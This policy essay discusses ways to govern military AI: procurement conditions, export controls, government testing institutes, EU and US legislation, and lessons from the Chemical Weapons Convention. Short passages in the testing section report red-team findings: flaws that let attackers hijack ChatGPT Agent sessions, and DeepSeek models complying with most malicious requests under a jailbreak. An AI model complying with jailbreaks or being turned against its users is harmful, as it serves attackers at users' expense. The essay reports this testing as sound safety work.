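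### Conditions in military purchasing

Armed forces buy much of their AI, so they can make safeguards a condition of the purchase. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, divide a typical purchase into six phases, most of which offer an opening:

1. The armed forces decide what they need. They can ask whether the task requires AI at all.
2. Officials write the technical requirements, such as a maximum error rate or a way to switch the system off.
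3. They look for suppliers and invite bids.
4. They compare the bids and choose a supplier. Independent testers can check its claims, and lawyers can check whether the weapon would be legal.
5. They sign and manage the contract, which can oblige the supplier to hand over test records and allow new checks as the system changes.
6. They review how the purchase turned out.

Safeguards are hard to add to a finished system, so the requirements matter a great deal. The contract is also important because it determines what the supplier has to prove and who is responsible for a failure.

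Britain has built some of this. Since November 2024 a directive has required responsible practices in all defense projects that include AI, and each military command has named a senior officer responsible for them. In November 2025 the defense ministry began a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which tests competing models for performance, reliability and security. But Britain also wants to finish digital projects within three years, and Goussac and Boulanin found that its new purchasing model does not specify how officials should apply the commitments on responsible AI.

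Ukraine gives speed more weight. Its military units can order directly from an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Suppliers reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. The government has said it does not intend to regulate AI in defense.

Purchasing conditions can also remove safeguards, as the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause did. According to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, the January 2026 memo behind that clause set up a Barrier Removal Board to waive what it calls blockers, including testing and contracting procedures. Officials can thus negotiate away checks that used to be the default. The memo also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days but did not define the term, R Street's *Tech leader* reports. Civilian agencies have a similar condition. Guidance from the Department of Energy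 (2026) explains that federal agencies must enforce two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, when they buy language models. A government can evidently write almost any aim into its purchases, whether or not it relates to safety.

Contracts are also a weak way to restrain the buyer. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that they bind only those who sign them. If an American agency breaks a term, the contractor usually has to keep working and claim money afterward, and a ruling may come months or years after the disputed use. Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was a more flexible type, in which even this procedure applies only if the parties have written it in. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should decide questions such as surveillance and lethal targeting. That seems right for limits on what the government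 may do. Contracts are well suited to requirements on the product, such as error rates and records, provided the ministry wants those requirements and employs people who can test the result.

### Export controls and company compliance

Under export controls, a government makes companies do much of the enforcement. An exporter works out whether its product is on a control list, checks the buyer against lists of restricted organizations, asks what the product is for, and applies for a license if the rules require one. It also keeps records so officials can check its decisions later.

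Large exporters do this work through an internal compliance program, with trained staff, audits and a way to stop a suspicious shipment. The European Union normally requires such a program from companies that want a single license for many shipments. American officials can reduce the penalty for a violation if the company had an effective program. The company knows its customers, and the threat of prosecution gives its compliance staff some authority over its sales staff.

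The case of Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design tools, shows both the strength and the limits of the system. In July 2025 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling its tools to a Chinese military university. The United States had restricted exports to the university since 2015 because its supercomputers were thought to support simulations of nuclear explosions. According to the Justice Department, the university bought under another name, and Cadence employees in China hid this from the company's compliance staff. The fine was large enough for other exporters to notice, but the sales had begun about ten years earlier.

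AI models are harder to control than chips or design tools because American export rules mostly do not cover software that anyone can download. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May, two days before companies had to comply.

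Governments also trade these controls against other interests. In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a license. By August it was granting licenses, after Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. The payment does not reduce any military risk the chip poses.

Coordination between exporting countries is weak too. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, which it can do alone because updates require consensus. Even perfect export controls would restrain only foreign buyers, leaving a country's own army free to use chips and models made at home.

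### Government testers

A government can employ experts to test models, as Britain has done since 2023 at what it now calls the AI Security Institute. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A developer usually agrees to give the testers access to a model before release. The testers try to get the model to give dangerous help or to break its safeguards, then report what they find so the company can fix it.

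In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said an attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take control of a session about half the time, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The testers helped, but OpenAI had chosen to make the agreement they worked under, and neither institute can forbid a release.

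Government testers don't need an agreement to test an open-weight model. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as evidence that American AI dominates. The measurements may well be sound, but China is unlikely to accept a rival government as the evaluator. SIPRI recommends that countries pool resources for testing, which might help, though the network of testing institutes that governments launched in 2024 did not include China.

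These institutes mostly study what a civilian user could do with a model. Testing weapons is the military's job, and in the Pentagon the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for it. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A cut that large could leave the government with the authority to test weapons but without the staff to do it.

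### Turning voluntary practice into law

The European Union has gone furthest in giving an industry code legal weight. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful ones. Independent experts drafted a code of practice with companies, researchers and campaign groups, and published it in July 2025. A company that signs can use the code to show it complies with the act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

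Refusal has different consequences here than it had after the Seoul summit, because Meta must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does. From August 2026, the act provides for fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This comes close to the license in the two-company example, because every competitor that sells in Europe faces the same rule, though purely military systems remain exempt.

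California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, whereas the Australian government took three months to learn of the Medicare breach. But California's definition of an incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a data breach that hurt nobody might not qualify.

The most relevant proposal for armed forces is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual American defense bill, finished in June 2026. It would turn the Pentagon's policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define the phrase in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses, and it could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

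No supplier could have imposed these duties by contract, and a future secretary of war could not cancel them with a memo. But the draft allows lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival bills, so it would not settle the dispute over which Anthropic lost its Pentagon business. Congress was still working on the defense bill in November.

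Legal duties can also reduce competition. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect the profits of established firms. A large company can hire staff to write safety reports more easily than a new one can. Limiting the heaviest duties to the largest models reduces this problem but leaves out the small models that armies put on drones.

### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

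The Chemical Weapons Convention is the fullest example of companies and governments building an arms control system together. In the 1980s Iraq used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and investigators found that Western companies had supplied chemicals and equipment. The chemical industry was already under pressure after the Bhopal disaster. In 1989 its representatives met delegates from more than 60 countries in Canberra and declared their support for a treaty.

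American manufacturers had by then been advising the negotiators for years. Companies also opened working plants to trial inspections, and governments held dozens of these inspections before they finished the text. From these trials, negotiators learned which records an inspector needs and how a plant can protect its trade secrets.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company that handles listed chemicals above certain quantities declares this to its own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW selects plants and sends inspectors at short notice to compare each plant with its declaration. They may also take samples to check that nobody is making a more dangerous chemical. A visit lasts at most four days at plants that handle the more dangerous industrial chemicals, and at most one day at plants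 that handle the most common ones. The treaty has a separate annex on keeping what the inspectors learn confidential.

A member that suspects cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected government may cover sensitive equipment but may not refuse the visit. No government has used this power, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

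The companies accepted all this partly because they sold little or nothing to chemical weapons programs, so they gave up almost no business and could hope to repair their reputation. Inspections were coming anyway, and companies could make them less disruptive by helping to design them. The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out. American manufacturers estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join, and they lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty, which it did in April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect.

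The system has worked better on companies than on determined governments. Syria used chemical weapons after joining. It lost some of its membership rights for failing to comply, as Wasil and colleagues note, but only after people had died.

AI lacks most of the conditions that made the chemical industry cooperative. Leading AI companies sell to armed forces and want to sell more. Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, so inspectors were checking that the two largest owners did what they had already decided to do. There has been no similar agreement on military AI. A chemical plant can also protect its trade secrets by covering its control panels while an inspector takes a sample from a pipe, but the trained model that an AI inspector would need to examine is itself the trade secret.

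The penalty on outsiders might be easier to copy. The few countries that supply advanced chips could refuse to sell them to governments that reject inspections. This would put pressure on most countries, but less on China, which is building its own chip industry. It would put none on the United States unless its allies were willing to withhold chips from it too.

Some companies have started to help write rules for military AI. In February 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for the industry, with Microsoft and Hitachi America among the collaborators (UNIDIR, 2026). The guidelines are also meant to help governments that buy AI. The chemical companies, however, were advising diplomats who had a mandate to write a treaty.

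### Several institutions instead of one

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency for superintelligence modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that no single body could govern AI. It expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, funds, and groups of cities and companies.

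The paper gives three reasons for using several bodies. They can work at the same time on separate problems, such as scientific advice, standards and military use. Each can choose suitable members, so a technical body can include companies and a security agreement can include only the governments it needs. They can also begin with declarations and shared practices before states can agree on a treaty.

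The main objection, which the paper itself raises, is that governments can forum shop, moving their efforts to a weaker body or creating a new one when they dislike one body's rules. In 2023, while the talks on autonomous weapons continued in Geneva, the United States promoted its own political declaration on military AI, which is not legally binding. A government that has endorsed the declaration can cite it when asked about its targeting software. The Carnegie Endowment also warns of gaps and duplication, and the split between civilian and military forums is already a large gap.

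But states can also choose a stronger forum, as those that wanted to ban landmines did. A single institution would not have prevented evasion either, since the powers that now choose among forums could have refused to join it or insisted on a veto. The main drawback of having several institutions is probably that weak promises become harder to tell from strong ones.

The Carnegie Endowment proposes that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset. That would give different bodies a common vocabulary, but a government could still choose the least demanding one. It would be more effective if institutions with real powers relied on the work of the others. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, has coordinated export controls on chemicals that could be used in weapons. Its members' licensing officers now work alongside the chemical weapons treaty's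 inspectors, so a country that evades one group may still be caught by the other.

Governments that export advanced AI chips could license sales only to data centers that accept tests by an approved body. This would prevent buyers from satisfying the rule by choosing a more lenient tester, but the exporting governments would first have to agree on which testers to approve.
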